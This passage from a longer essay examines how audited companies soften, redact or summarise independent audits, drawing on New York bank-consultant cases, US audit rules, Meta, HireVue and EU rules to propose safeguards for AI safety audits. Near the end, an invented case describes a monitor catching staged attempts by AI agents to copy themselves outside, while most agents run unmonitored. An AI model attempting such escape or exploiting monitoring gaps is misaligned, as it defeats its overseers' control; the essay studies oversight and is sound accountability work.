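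Promontory also left things out before anybody asked. It included a timeline for Standard Chartered's Jersey branch, where potential violations fell over time, but not the timelines for Dubai, where they rose. An analyst had warned colleagues that the Dubai graphics showed "painful information" and to expect "strong pushback" from the bank and its lawyers. Promontory's own lawyers later confirmed that potential violations in Dubai had increased more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. Even someone with every draft and client comment could have missed this omission, because Promontory had anticipated the client's objection. METR had no $54.5 million contract to protect, but its worry about discouraging future invitations could affect a report in the same way.

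The two employees who ran much of the project said independence was essential to it. One testified that Promontory would correct a client's address or change a font on request, but would never change the substance. Many of the edits in the table do look stylistic when read one at a time. The bank's lawyers also had a respectable argument for avoiding the phrase "potential violations". They said the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions disliked it because it resembled one of the office's legal terms, and that a consultant should not make legal judgements. However, Promontory had used the phrase in its own project plans throughout, and the lawyers used it themselves when they wrote to that office in October 2011.

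Other explanations were harder to believe. A managing director testified that a "sterile" title meant a "factually accurate" one, and an analyst thought softening the language might mean making it "more eloquent".

When DFS published its findings on August 3, 2015, it said it would stop giving Promontory access to confidential supervisory information, which effectively shut the firm out of much of its New York work. Promontory accused DFS of "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris, 2016) and promised to go to court (American Banker, *Promontory to Pay $15M, Negotiates NY Ban Down to Six Months*). Two weeks later, Promontory settled for $15 million and a six-month ban on new work that required such access.

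In the settlement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, Promontory admitted only that some of its actions "did not meet the Department's current requirements". The word "current" leaves open whether Promontory had broken any rule that applied in 2010 and 2011. No court tested the case, and DFS chose which emails to quote. But readers can judge the changes in wording, and most of them do not look like corrections.

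### Influence without a veto

DFS describes the banks making requests, objections and demands. It does not describe a contractual right to approve the reports, and under one of its contracts Promontory's work was to be independent in its thoroughness and consistency. The banks' comments therefore gave them much of what an approval right would have. This suggests that a right to comment can be harmful even when the auditor formally has the last word.

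A right to redact would have helped the banks less than consultants who were willing to change their reports. Standard Chartered could have blacked out the branch names and figures as non-public information, but the regulators would have seen the gaps and probably asked about them. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi could not have used redaction to turn PwC's warning into a reassurance. But a contract that limits an audited company to redactions does not stop the auditor from making other changes that the company suggests, so somebody needs a record of those suggestions.

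### New York's code of conduct

Deloitte's settlement in 2013 came with a code of conduct that tries to create part of such a record. DFS said it would apply the code whenever a bank hired a consultant under an agreement with DFS or an order from it. According to Accounting Today, the main terms are:

- The bank and the consultant tell DFS about all work the consultant has done for the bank in the previous three years.
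- Their contract requires the consultant to base its conclusions on its own judgement and not the bank's.
- The final report lists every bank employee who substantively reviewed or commented on drafts of the findings, conclusions or recommendations.
- The consultant tells DFS about any disagreement with the bank over a material matter.
- Both sides keep records of recommendations that the bank did not adopt, and give them to DFS.
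- DFS meets the consultant at least monthly, and the bank agrees that the two may talk without it.

DFS modelled PwC's required reforms on the Deloitte agreement, as Investment Executive noted in 2014.

On its face, the code would have covered Deloitte's review, which regulators had required. It may not have covered PwC's and Promontory's reviews, which the banks seem to have commissioned themselves. A company could likewise avoid the code by volunteering for an audit before anyone orders one.

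The terms would also have exposed some edits better than others. A list of commenters would have shown DFS that the bank's compliance managers had read PwC's draft, but not that they had asked PwC to reverse its warning. The duty to report disagreements helps only if the consultant still disagrees. Deloitte's partner agreed to the cut and PwC gave in, so each firm could have said that no disagreement remained. The record of rejected recommendations would have helped more, because PwC recommended a forensic investigation and the bank refused. DFS says it did not learn of that recommendation at the time.

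Promontory's settlement added a stronger duty. Promontory must document every change it makes to a report for DFS at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyers, whether or not DFS ordered the work. DFS can ask for documentation to check that Promontory complies. Such a log would have exposed the branch data and the renamed slide, but not the Dubai timelines, which Promontory seems to have dropped without a request.

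### Did the code work?

All three firms did the work in question before the code existed, so none of these cases tests it. The best evidence is the case of Kroll, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi's next consultant, whose appointment DFS approved under the bank's June 2013 settlement. DFS announced the code that same month as a model for consultants it approved, so the code or something like it probably applied to Kroll.

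Kroll reported in March 2017 that the bank lacked "a critical compliance mindset and culture, at least regarding U.S. dollar issues". One former compliance official told Kroll that the bank's compliance function was a "dumpster fire".

DFS alleged in its court filing that the bank obstructed Kroll in other ways. Bank staff told Kroll that fixes to the bank's screening software were working, although an internal audit had found that they were failing in several countries. The bank dismissed its New York compliance chief, who had been open with Kroll. In April 2017 it began requiring employees to notify its regulatory affairs office before speaking to Kroll about US sanctions and money-laundering rules, and to have someone from that office present.

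Then the bank changed regulators. It applied for a federal licence on October 30, 2017, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency approved it eight days later. The next day, the bank ended Kroll's engagement and DFS's access.

No court ruled on these allegations. Bloomberg Law's *MUFG Pays New York $33 Million After Shifting to OCC Oversight* (2019) describes the settlement as the end of "a messy regulatory divorce". In its own statement, the bank stressed that DFS had released all its claims and accepted the federal licences (MUFG, 2019). The new regulator supported part of Kroll's assessment, finding deficiencies in the bank's compliance programme going back to June 2016 (OCC, 2019), but this does not show that the bank obstructed anyone.

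If DFS's account is accurate, the bank no longer got a softened report, so it tried to limit what the consultant could learn and finally removed the consultant. This is modest evidence that the code, or DFS's close supervision, protected the text. But it is only one case, and if another consultant had softened a report since 2013, that would stay hidden until somebody demanded the drafts again.

### What carries over to AI audits

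An AI company could likewise ask an auditor to rename a table of safeguard failures or replace a warning with a statement that the method was appropriate, and could plausibly describe either change as an improvement in clarity or tone. The bank cases show that such descriptions can hide changes a reader would care about. They do not show that METR softened anything when it edited its OpenAI report for clarity and tone.

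These cases are weak evidence of how often consultants change reports for clients. DFS investigated banks that had broken sanctions law on a large scale, and those banks had far more to hide than a company with a disappointing test result. Consultants who refused a client's edits would not have made the news. The three firms were also selling their services, while METR takes no fee from the companies it examines. A commercial AI auditor would have a motive closer to Promontory's. During the project, one of Promontory's analysts said "the most important thing" was to finish without jeopardising the relationship with the bank.

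The readers are different too. The banks wanted to avoid questions because regulators had the power to ask them and follow up. Most readers of a public AI report have no such power, so a vague heading that might have delayed DFS for a week could mislead them permanently.

The bank cases differ from AI audits mainly in who had power over the auditor. DFS could obtain drafts and emails, question the authors under oath, and cut off a consultant's access to the confidential supervisory information that nearly all bank compliance work requires. Promontory settled within about two weeks of losing that access. In the voluntary AI audits METR has carried out, the company controls access, so an auditor has more to fear from annoying the company than from softening a report.

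Regulators do not automatically have such powers, even in banking. PYMNTS's *Beware! Banks, Consultancies* reports that, before the Deloitte settlement, a lawyer for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had asked Congress for the power to seek sanctions against independent contractors. The sanctions DFS imposed were also fairly narrow. *PwC fined for protecting bank that it monitored* (Gandel, 2014) points out that PwC could still do plenty of work helping banks comply with regulators during its ban. Promontory's $15 million payment was just over a quarter of its revenue from the project.

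An AI auditor could adopt parts of the New York code without waiting for a law. It could name the company employees who commented on its drafts, and log each change they suggested and how it responded. But a log that only the auditor and the company can read would not have exposed Deloitte or PwC, because in both cases the consultant and its client already knew what had changed.

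## Rules for handling drafts and disagreements

When Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi objected to PwC's warning, the two sides settled the matter in private and regulators saw only the result. US government auditors must include much of this kind of disagreement in the report itself, under the Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book. The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress, and many state and local auditors also follow its standards. The 2024 revision covers performance audits (which examine how well a programme works) that begin on or after December 15, 2025.

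### Publishing the audited body's objections

Under the Yellow Book, auditors must obtain the responsible officials' views on the audit's findings, conclusions and recommendations, normally by sending them a draft. The auditors then publish the officials' written comments or a summary of them. If the officials comment only in conversation, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it.

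The auditors have to assess any comment from the officials that conflicts with the draft. They change the report if the evidence supports the comment, and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree. If the officials do not respond within a reasonable time, the auditors publish anyway and tell readers that they received no comments.

The main benefit is that officials have to be willing to defend their objections in public. That is easy with an honest correction, but much harder with a request to delete a warning because it might worry regulators.

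However, the auditor decides which comments count as "technical", and readers can't check those decisions. The Yellow Book uses the term for points of fact and editorial suggestions, which auditors may mention but need not publish. In its own reports, GAO often says only that it incorporated such comments "as appropriate". Comments about findings are not supposed to count as technical, but Promontory's blander slide title could have passed as a technical comment.

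As under New York's code, an auditor who gives in before publication has no disagreement left to explain. GAO has less reason than most auditors to give in, because it has a legal right to federal agencies' records and an agency cannot turn down its next audit. An AI auditor who adopted the same procedure would not have those protections.

Two smaller requirements would be easy to apply to AI safety audits. According to GAO's *Report Content*, auditors must describe the nature of any confidential information they left out. If readers could think an audit covered more than it did, the auditors should also state which issues it didn't cover. METR already does something similar in its reports on AI companies.

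### When pressure on an auditor is illegal

Publishing written comments does not prevent threats made over the phone. US law directly bans such threats in financial audits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor was found to have approved misleading accounts. Section 303 forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor in order to make the company's financial statements materially misleading.

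The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, put the ban into effect in 2003 through Rule 13b2-2. The test has two parts:

1. The person acted to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor.
2. The person knew, or should have known, that the action could make the financial statements materially misleading if it succeeded.

The words "if it succeeded" mean that an executive can break the rule even if the auditor does not give in. "Should have known" means that the SEC need not prove that the executive wanted false accounts. When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave examples of improper influence, such as offering the auditor future work, threatening to cancel a contract over an accounting dispute, or supplying a misleading legal analysis. A finance chief may still argue forcefully that the auditor has misread a contract, as long as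 the argument is honest.

In September 2024 the SEC sued three former leaders of Kubient, an advertising technology company. It alleged that Kubient had recorded $1.3 million in revenue for testing an AI tool that detects advertising fraud, but had not carried out the tests as claimed. It also alleged that Kubient's auditor had been misled about this. The former chief executive pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a parallel criminal case. Another of the three had chaired the board's audit committee, the body an auditor would normally approach with a problem.

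That case was about deception, which is easier to prove than pressure. A remark such as "we hope to work with you again" would probably not break the rule, although it could have the same effect as a threat. Worry about future investigations affected METR's OpenAI report, but METR does not describe any threat behind that worry.

The rule also covers only financial statements, so it would not have applied to the New York bank reports and does not apply to an audit of a safeguard. An equivalent for AI would need its own definition of "materially misleading", which would be hard to write. Financial statements follow detailed accounting standards, but there are no comparable standards for whether a model is safe enough. A narrower ban on giving auditors false evidence or threatening them over a finding still seems worth having. It would rarely settle an argument about wording, but it would make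 the worst tactics risky for the executives who use them.

### Audit cards

AI evaluators have no uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). To standardise what auditors disclose, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Audit Cards* that every evaluation report include six kinds of context, either on a separate card or in the report itself. They drew the list from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts.

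They then scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, for how fully each disclosed this context. A score of 0 meant no disclosure, 1 minimal disclosure and 2 comprehensive disclosure.

| Kind of context | What the auditor should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, background and track record | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the auditor tested and why, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
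| Method | How the test worked and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Level of access to the model, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the auditor, and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Any independent review, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |

The reports scored lowest on the information readers most need to judge a company's influence. Only three of the 20 gave any detail on auditor selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Those three mostly described contracts with the people whose performance was compared with the AI's, rather than contracts with the auditors. Seven reports described the resources available, and none explained when its results would become obsolete.

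Of the 20 reports, seven were by outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and all seven scored zero on integrity. Developers wrote the other 13 about their own models, so it might be unfair to expect those to say much about auditors. Practice has improved since then. METR's notes on independence, which began appearing later in 2025, include much of what was missing.

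Rules and company policies were not much better. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, from the EU's AI Act to Anthropic's safety policy. Eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process, and two did so for access and resources.

These scores measure disclosure, not quality. An auditor could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the report and explaining why. The scale is also crude, and filling in a card takes time that a small team may not have. Readers still have to trust the auditor to fill it in honestly, though critics can later point to a false statement on the card.

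As the paper describes them, none of the six kinds of context covers what the audited company asked the auditor to change. "Review" means independent experts checking the methods and readers sending in corrections. METR could have completed a card for its OpenAI investigation without mentioning that OpenAI had commented on its drafts. Adding one line about the company's comments would fix this.

### The AEF-1 standard

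An audit card records the conditions an auditor worked under, however bad they were. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is meant to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Evaluators complete its checklist, as METR did for its report on four companies' internal models.

AEF-1 requires that the company have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in AI companies, and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

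In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and for private conversations with relevant employees. For transparency, its conditions would let evaluators describe their methods, findings, access and the terms of the work. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, and companies would get only a limited time to redact, on listed grounds such as security and privacy. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to codify such conditions, but its signatories want companies to go much further.

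Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also notes that the clause on control applies to the company under evaluation but not to its competitors, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's stake.

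The employment loophole has already appeared in a November 2026 METR assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures page for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. That is to METR's credit, but a minimum standard is mainly useful for evaluators who would rather disclose less. Two more lines on the form could cover employment in the past few years and any current job talks.

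The more serious criticism is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator who softens a finding to be invited back. That is true, but probably no disclosure form could. Every evaluator who depends on voluntary access has the same conflict, so ticking a box to admit it would tell readers nothing new. The Forum's letter has a more promising answer, which is to protect evaluators from retaliation and give them funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

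Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also objects that the Forum's twelve members are closely tied to the AI industry and to one another. They are therefore writing the rules for their own independence. Professions often begin by writing their own rules, but the members' position is a reason for someone else to write the next version.

### A dispute over one sentence

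Suppose an auditor tests a filter that should stop a chatbot from answering questions about making biological weapons. The draft report contains the sentence "The safeguard failed in 12% of trials", based on 30 failures in 250 trials. The company thinks the figure is too high. (The case is invented.)

The contract gives the company ten working days to comment, within the 7 to 30 days GAO usually allows agencies. On the ninth day the company sends four requests. A manager also phones to say the figure will look terrible next to a competitor's, and the auditor writes down what the manager said.

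Because the review period is fixed, the company can't delay the report until after a product launch by asking for one more meeting. The final report includes the dates, so readers know that the company had time to find mistakes and whether it sent any comments.

A deadline can also leave a real error in the report if the company needs three weeks to trace it. The auditor could allow one extension for evidence that the company can describe in advance, and publish its reason for doing so. Errors found later can also be fixed. Under the Yellow Book, as Deschutes County's *GAGAS Chapter 9* summarises it, auditors who discover after publication that their evidence was insufficient can withdraw the report but must post a notice of the withdrawal.

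The auditor enters each request in a log and publishes the log with the report.

| The company's request | Its reason | The auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop counting ten of the failures | The filter was offline because of a fault in the auditor's test set-up | Accepted, but the auditor removes every trial with the fault |
| Stop counting eight other failures | The answers were too vague to help anyone | Rejected, because the test plan counted any answer to a banned question |
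| Replace "failed in 12% of trials" with "blocked over 95% of attempts" | The new wording is more balanced | Rejected |
| State that the testers were experts | Ordinary users would succeed less often | Accepted |

The company got 4.8% by leaving 12 failures in 250 trials, but it looked for the fault only among the failures. The auditor searches all 250 trials and finds the fault in ten failures and in four trials where the chatbot refused to answer even without the filter. Removing all 14 leaves 20 failures in 236 trials, or 8.5%. Before accepting this figure, the auditor also checks what the real product does when the filter goes offline. If it still answers the question, the ten failures are genuine and should stay in.

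So the safeguard's reported failure rate falls from 12% of trials in the draft to 8.5% in the final report. A reader who knew only about that change might reasonably suspect the company of persuading the auditor to soften the result. The log lets the reader see that the auditor made a mistake, that the company was right to point it out, and that the company also tried to get a more flattering sentence. New York required Promontory to keep a similar record of changes, but for a regulator rather than the public.

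Like Promontory's, this log would miss anything the auditor softened before the company asked. The auditor must also be able to keep the log. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could include rules for keeping, deleting or escrowing evaluators' notes, and warns that too much company control over those notes could undermine an assessment's independence. If the contract let the company order the notes destroyed, the log of its requests might be destroyed too. Leaving a copy of the log with a third party would prevent that.

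The company still objects to counting the eight vague answers as failures, so it writes a one-page response, which the auditor publishes in full. The company argues that without those eight, the safeguard failed in 12 of 236 trials, or about 5%. The auditor replies in one paragraph that it set the definition of failure before the trials began, and that changing it afterwards would let either side pick the result.

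Readers now know that the two sides agree about what happened in every trial and disagree only about what counts as a failure. A biologist concerned with practical help to an attacker might prefer the company's figure, while someone who wants to know how often the filter lets a question through should use the auditor's. Readers can judge for themselves which is better if the report gives the number of trials and each side's definition of failure. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends disclosing enough for readers to assess an evaluation's quality and limits, and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible.

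A published response can also mislead readers. The company might write ten pages of minor objections that make a sound finding look doubtful, or put "about 5%" in a press release that far more people read than the report. A length limit and the auditor's right to reply help with the long list of objections. This procedure doesn't prevent the misleading press release, though journalists who check the report will find the auditor's figure.

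Most disputes should end there. It makes sense to refer a dispute to a higher body if the company tries to keep the finding out of the report altogether. Suppose the company uses a redaction right to black out "8.5%" as a trade secret and hints that it may use another auditor next year. The auditor then takes the matter to the safety committee of the company's board. The Forum asks for this kind of direct contact in its letter.

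The committee could order the managers to restore the figure, but it should have no power to change the figure. If the contract allows the auditor to report the referral, readers learn that somebody disputed the redaction and how the dispute ended. They would have good reason to worry if the committee upheld the redaction, since a failure rate is of very little use to a competitor. But the committee's members are directors of the same company and may want the product launch as much as the managers do. The Kubient case shows that an auditor cannot always count on a board committee.

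A regulator would be a better judge, particularly of the hint about next year. Under a rule like the SEC's, it could ask whether the hint was an attempt to coerce the auditor and whether a report without the figure would have been materially misleading. For now, the auditor would struggle to find a regulator that does this. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California passed two laws in September, one setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and the other creating a registry of evaluators. A registry may help a company find a qualified auditor, but the auditor in this dispute needs someone who can order the company to remove the redaction.

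## Redacted, summarised and withheld reports

A company that accepts every word of an auditor's report can still decide how much of it outsiders read. Blacking out a failure rate is crude, because readers can see the gap. Meta instead published its own summary of an outside assessment. HireVue, which sells hiring software, quoted an audit in a press release and let people read the rest only if they promised not to share it. Both companies gave reasons, some of them good.

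### Meta's assessment of its role in India

In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, commissioned an independent assessment of its effects on human rights in India, its largest market. The law firm Foley Hoag interviewed 40 academics, journalists and members of civil society groups, surveyed more than 2,000 people, and finished its research in June 2021.

That November, rights groups told the Wall Street Journal that the company had narrowed the scope of the draft and was delaying it. They suspected it was doing this by raising technical objections and demanding more data, according to JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022). Outsiders can't easily judge these complaints, because a client that receives a weak draft should ask for more data. A Foley Hoag partner told Reuters that such projects are complex in a country as large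 and diverse as India, and Meta's director of human rights policy said the company wanted its assessments to be thorough, as Culliford reported in January 2022.

In July 2022 Meta published a four-page summary on India in an 83-page global report. Meta wrote the summary itself, and nothing in it shows that Foley Hoag considered it fair. Meta mentions risks "caused by third parties", such as users who incite hatred, and names the areas in which Foley Hoag made recommendations. It does not disclose the recommendations but, as TIME pointed out, goes on to describe what it was already doing in India.

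Meta gave security as its reason, citing Principle 21(c) of the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which says a company's disclosures should not endanger its staff or the people it affects. Iain Levine, a human rights adviser at Meta, told rights groups in private briefings that his team had wanted to publish more, but that people "at the highest levels of the company" had decided this was impossible for security reasons. The Wall Street Journal obtained recordings of the briefings and reported on them in *Meta Officials Cite Security Concerns for Failing to Release Full India Hate-Speech Study* (2022).

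Publication may have endangered interviewees and Meta's employees in India. Foley Hoag kept its interviewees' names even from Meta, but a hostile reader might have guessed who had described a particular incident. Publishing a recommendation about content moderation seems less likely to endanger anyone. Meta had also published more about other countries, including the whole of a 2018 assessment of Myanmar and executive summaries with the recommendations for Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) uses the same UN principles to criticise Meta, because under them companies should also publish enough for outsiders to judge their response.

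The most serious allegation was that Meta moderated posts in a way that favoured India's ruling party. According to Meta, the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed". Human Rights Watch complained that Meta had not explained why. Meta might have excluded the question, Foley Hoag might have thought it unanswerable, or there might have been too little evidence. The full report would probably show which, but Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything further.

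A summary also doesn't show where material has been left out. One interviewee, the legal scholar Ritumbra Manuvie, had told Foley Hoag that Facebook helped fringe groups to hunt down interfaith couples and expose their personal details. She knew the summary omitted this only because she had supplied the information, and she could not tell whether Meta or Foley Hoag had left it out.

### HireVue's quotation

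HireVue's software scores job candidates on video interviews and games. In April and May 2020 ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of the software, ready-made tests for early-career candidates. The highest scorers went on to an in-person interview, and the lowest were rejected.

In a press release the following January, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The sentence in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) begins "The assessments", which in context means the ready-made tests. HireVue's bracketed substitution made the finding seem to cover everything the company sold. The press release later mentioned early-career candidates, but called them "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily common or representative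 of HireVue's business, and that its review was "not a comprehensive audit". ORCAA had also relied on HireVue's account of which problems the company had since fixed.

Anyone could read those caveats after signing a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution did so and concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. But he could not quote the passages that supported this because he had agreed not to share the document in any way. His article for Fast Company survives in a repost by Low (2021), *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*.

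HireVue told its critics in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that it had been transparent, since the report was available and the press release specified the scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said HireVue had been open to a broader audit but ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one case. She said the case overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates took, and that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access. But Engler thought the report made clear that ORCAA had proposed a wider examination. The report states only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, which doesn't settle which account is right. O'Neil told The Markup she could not comment.

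Determined readers could learn ORCAA's findings, and HireVue may have been more open than its competitors, because The Markup found that nondisclosure agreements covered nearly all such audits. But HireVue's agreement shielded the press release from correction, because critics could describe ORCAA's caveats but not print them next to HireVue's quotation, and ORCAA was not commenting. Little in the eight pages looks like a trade secret. By April 2022 the full report could be downloaded from HireVue's website, as HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) noted.

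An auditor could guard against this by keeping the right to correct the company's public statements about the audit. This right would not harm a company that described the audit accurately.

### The European Union's publication rules

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs matters such as illegal content and the protection of children, leaves companies much less choice. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, X and YouTube, must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Under Article 42, they must send the full report to the European Commission and a national regulator as soon as it is complete, and publish it within three months of receiving it.

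Before publication the company may remove information on four grounds:

- It is confidential to the company or its users.
- It would create significant weaknesses in the service's security.
- It would undermine public security.
- It would harm users.

The company must justify each removal to the regulators. The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* adds that companies should black out text rather than delete it, so that the public can tell how much is missing. A company may paraphrase a confidential passage if absolutely necessary. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the law.

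The Commission uses "confidential" more narrowly than OpenAI's published contract excerpts, where the term covers the auditor's own work product. Following EU case law, the Commission requires that only a limited number of people know the information, that disclosure could cause serious harm, and that the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in publication. A company might, for example, want to black out a safeguard's failure rate. Few people would know the figure, and publishing it might well hurt sales, but the company would struggle to show that its interest in hiding a failing safeguard outweighed the public's interest in knowing about it.

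These rules would have prohibited what Meta did with the India assessment, because a company cannot claim confidentiality over a whole report. They would probably have prohibited HireVue's agreement too, since the Commission says that companies should not prevent users from accessing the reports. The Act did not yet apply, so it covered neither document.

### What the published audits show

When X published its first audit in 2024, it left in plenty of criticism. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) says that X appeared to treat accounts with large followings or "verified" status differently from others. It also says that the auditors could not gather enough evidence to decide whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. The published copy omits the names of the audit team, which is easy to defend on privacy grounds. FTI itself withheld the documents attesting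 to its expertise, because a public report could circulate without limit, and invited interested parties to request them in writing.

The companies' own risk assessments, which are subject to the same redaction rules, first appeared late that year. In *DSA risk assessment reports*, Albert (2024) found blacked-out text in those from TikTok and X and few marked redactions elsewhere. He could not rule out unmarked redactions, since only the regulators could compare the published and unredacted versions. A more cynical possible explanation is that the documents were too vague to contain anything worth redacting.

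The larger gaps in the audits arose before redaction, when auditors declined to give an opinion on some provisions because the Commission was already investigating the company. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counts 14 such provisions in Ernst & Young's audit of Facebook, including the main ones on protecting minors and assessing risks to society, and six in KPMG's audit of TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might have contrary evidence they had not seen.

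Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law. The redaction rule lets a company remove sensitive information from the public version, but it doesn't let an auditor leave the work undone. Nor had the auditors cited secrecy as the problem, and Ernst & Young stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI, by contrast, gave conclusions on X's handling of risks, some of them negative, even though the Commission was investigating the same obligations.

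For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, concedes that the law allows a change of auditor and that some EU audit rules even require one periodically, but considers this change conspicuous. Readers can see from the second report that BDO gave no opinion, and even a strict redaction rule could not have supplied one. They would need the first report to learn what an auditor had found on those obligations.

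### How to read a redaction summary statement

The Digital Services Act requires companies to explain their redactions to regulators, but not to the public. A redaction summary statement gives the public some of that explanation. For example, METR wrote in its report on four companies' internal models that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company.

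That sentence is more useful than silence, but almost every word limits it.

"Redacted" covers only what the auditor learned but could not publish. It excludes documents that a company never gave METR and claims that METR decided on its own to leave out.

METR decides which redactions are important, which it calls "a subjective judgment call". Its need for good relations with the companies could lead it to consider a redaction unimportant. A reader may also have a different threshold. For example, a security engineer might want to know which monitoring software a company used, even though the brand would not have changed METR's conclusion. And if a company removes 15 details, each can be unimportant by itself even though all 15 together would have changed how worried a reader was.

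"Our conclusions" means the answers to the questions that the auditor examined. METR's main conclusion was about the AI agents inside the participating companies taken together, and the companies could ask METR to anonymise facts about them. Knowing which company had a particular weakness might not change a conclusion about the group, but it could matter a great deal to that company's customers.

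"Participating" leaves out any company that made a silent exit. If a fifth had withdrawn, the sentence would have been just as true.

The redaction summary statement is meant to detect what Buck Shlegeris calls "evidence-laundering", in which an auditor reaches a public conclusion from private facts that the report does not state. He means no criticism by the term and expects to change it. An auditor who writes "on the basis of private information, the monitor is adequate" is doing this, but one who writes "the monitor missed 4 of 10 test cases" is not, even though readers can't check the number. A clean statement means only that the auditor's conclusions do not depend much on removed facts, but readers may easily take it to mean that they know everything important about the company.

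### A true statement that misleads

Suppose a company hires an auditor to test the software that monitors its AI agents for attempts to copy themselves to outside computers. The audit covers the monitor on the company's coding platform in March. The auditor stages 50 attempts there, and the monitor catches 47.

While reading the company's records, the auditor learns that only a fifth of the company's agents run on the coding platform. The others run on a research platform that has no monitor. The auditor mentions this in a background paragraph. The company redacts the whole paragraph because it reveals how the company divides its computing power between coding and research, which is commercially sensitive.

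The auditor now has to write the redaction summary statement. The report's main conclusion is that the monitor caught 94% of staged attempts on the coding platform in March, and the redacted paragraph does not affect that figure. So the auditor truthfully writes that the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The company announces that an independent audit found that its monitor stops 94% of escape attempts. A journalist checks the report, sees the statement and wrongly concludes that nothing important is missing. Nobody has lied to the journalist and the redaction was defensible, but four-fifths of the company's agents could try to escape without any monitor watching them.

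The auditor could prevent most of the damage by adding one sentence: "The company removed information about how much of its AI use this monitor covers, which was outside our scope." A competitor would learn very little from this, and the journalist would know what to ask. A general rule would be harder to write. The auditor cannot be expected to judge what matters to every question it did not study, but it can say whether a removed fact would change how a reasonable reader applies the findings. It could also give the number of redactions and the reason for each, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. The company might refuse to allow the extra sentence, so the contract would need to bar the company from redacting it.

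### Comparing the remedies

Labelling redactions is the easiest remedy, and it works best if each label gives the reason for the removal. In the invented case, a label reading "paragraph removed: allocation of computing power" might have made the journalist curious. Labels would have helped a lot with the India assessment, because readers could have seen whether Meta had removed a few names or most of the findings. Labels help less when a company paraphrases a passage, as the EU's rules sometimes permit, unless it labels the paraphrase too.

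But labels leave the information secret, and sometimes someone outside the company needs it. Tiered access gives different readers different versions of a report. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators get the full text and everyone else gets a redacted version. Of the four remedies, this would help most in the invented case, because a regulator who read about the research platform could ask about it regardless of the auditor's scope.

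The private reports that METR wrote for the four companies come closest to tiered access in AI auditing. However, each report went to the company it was about, so no outsider with power over the company was guaranteed to see more than the public did. A company's board would be a better second tier than its managers, and a regulator would be better than either.

HireVue's agreement shows a risk of creating a tier for journalists or researchers, because it let them read the full text but left them unable to prove that the public description was misleading. People with privileged access to a report should at least be free to say publicly whether the public version is fair. More readers also make a leak more likely, so a tier that includes details of a working attack has to stay small.

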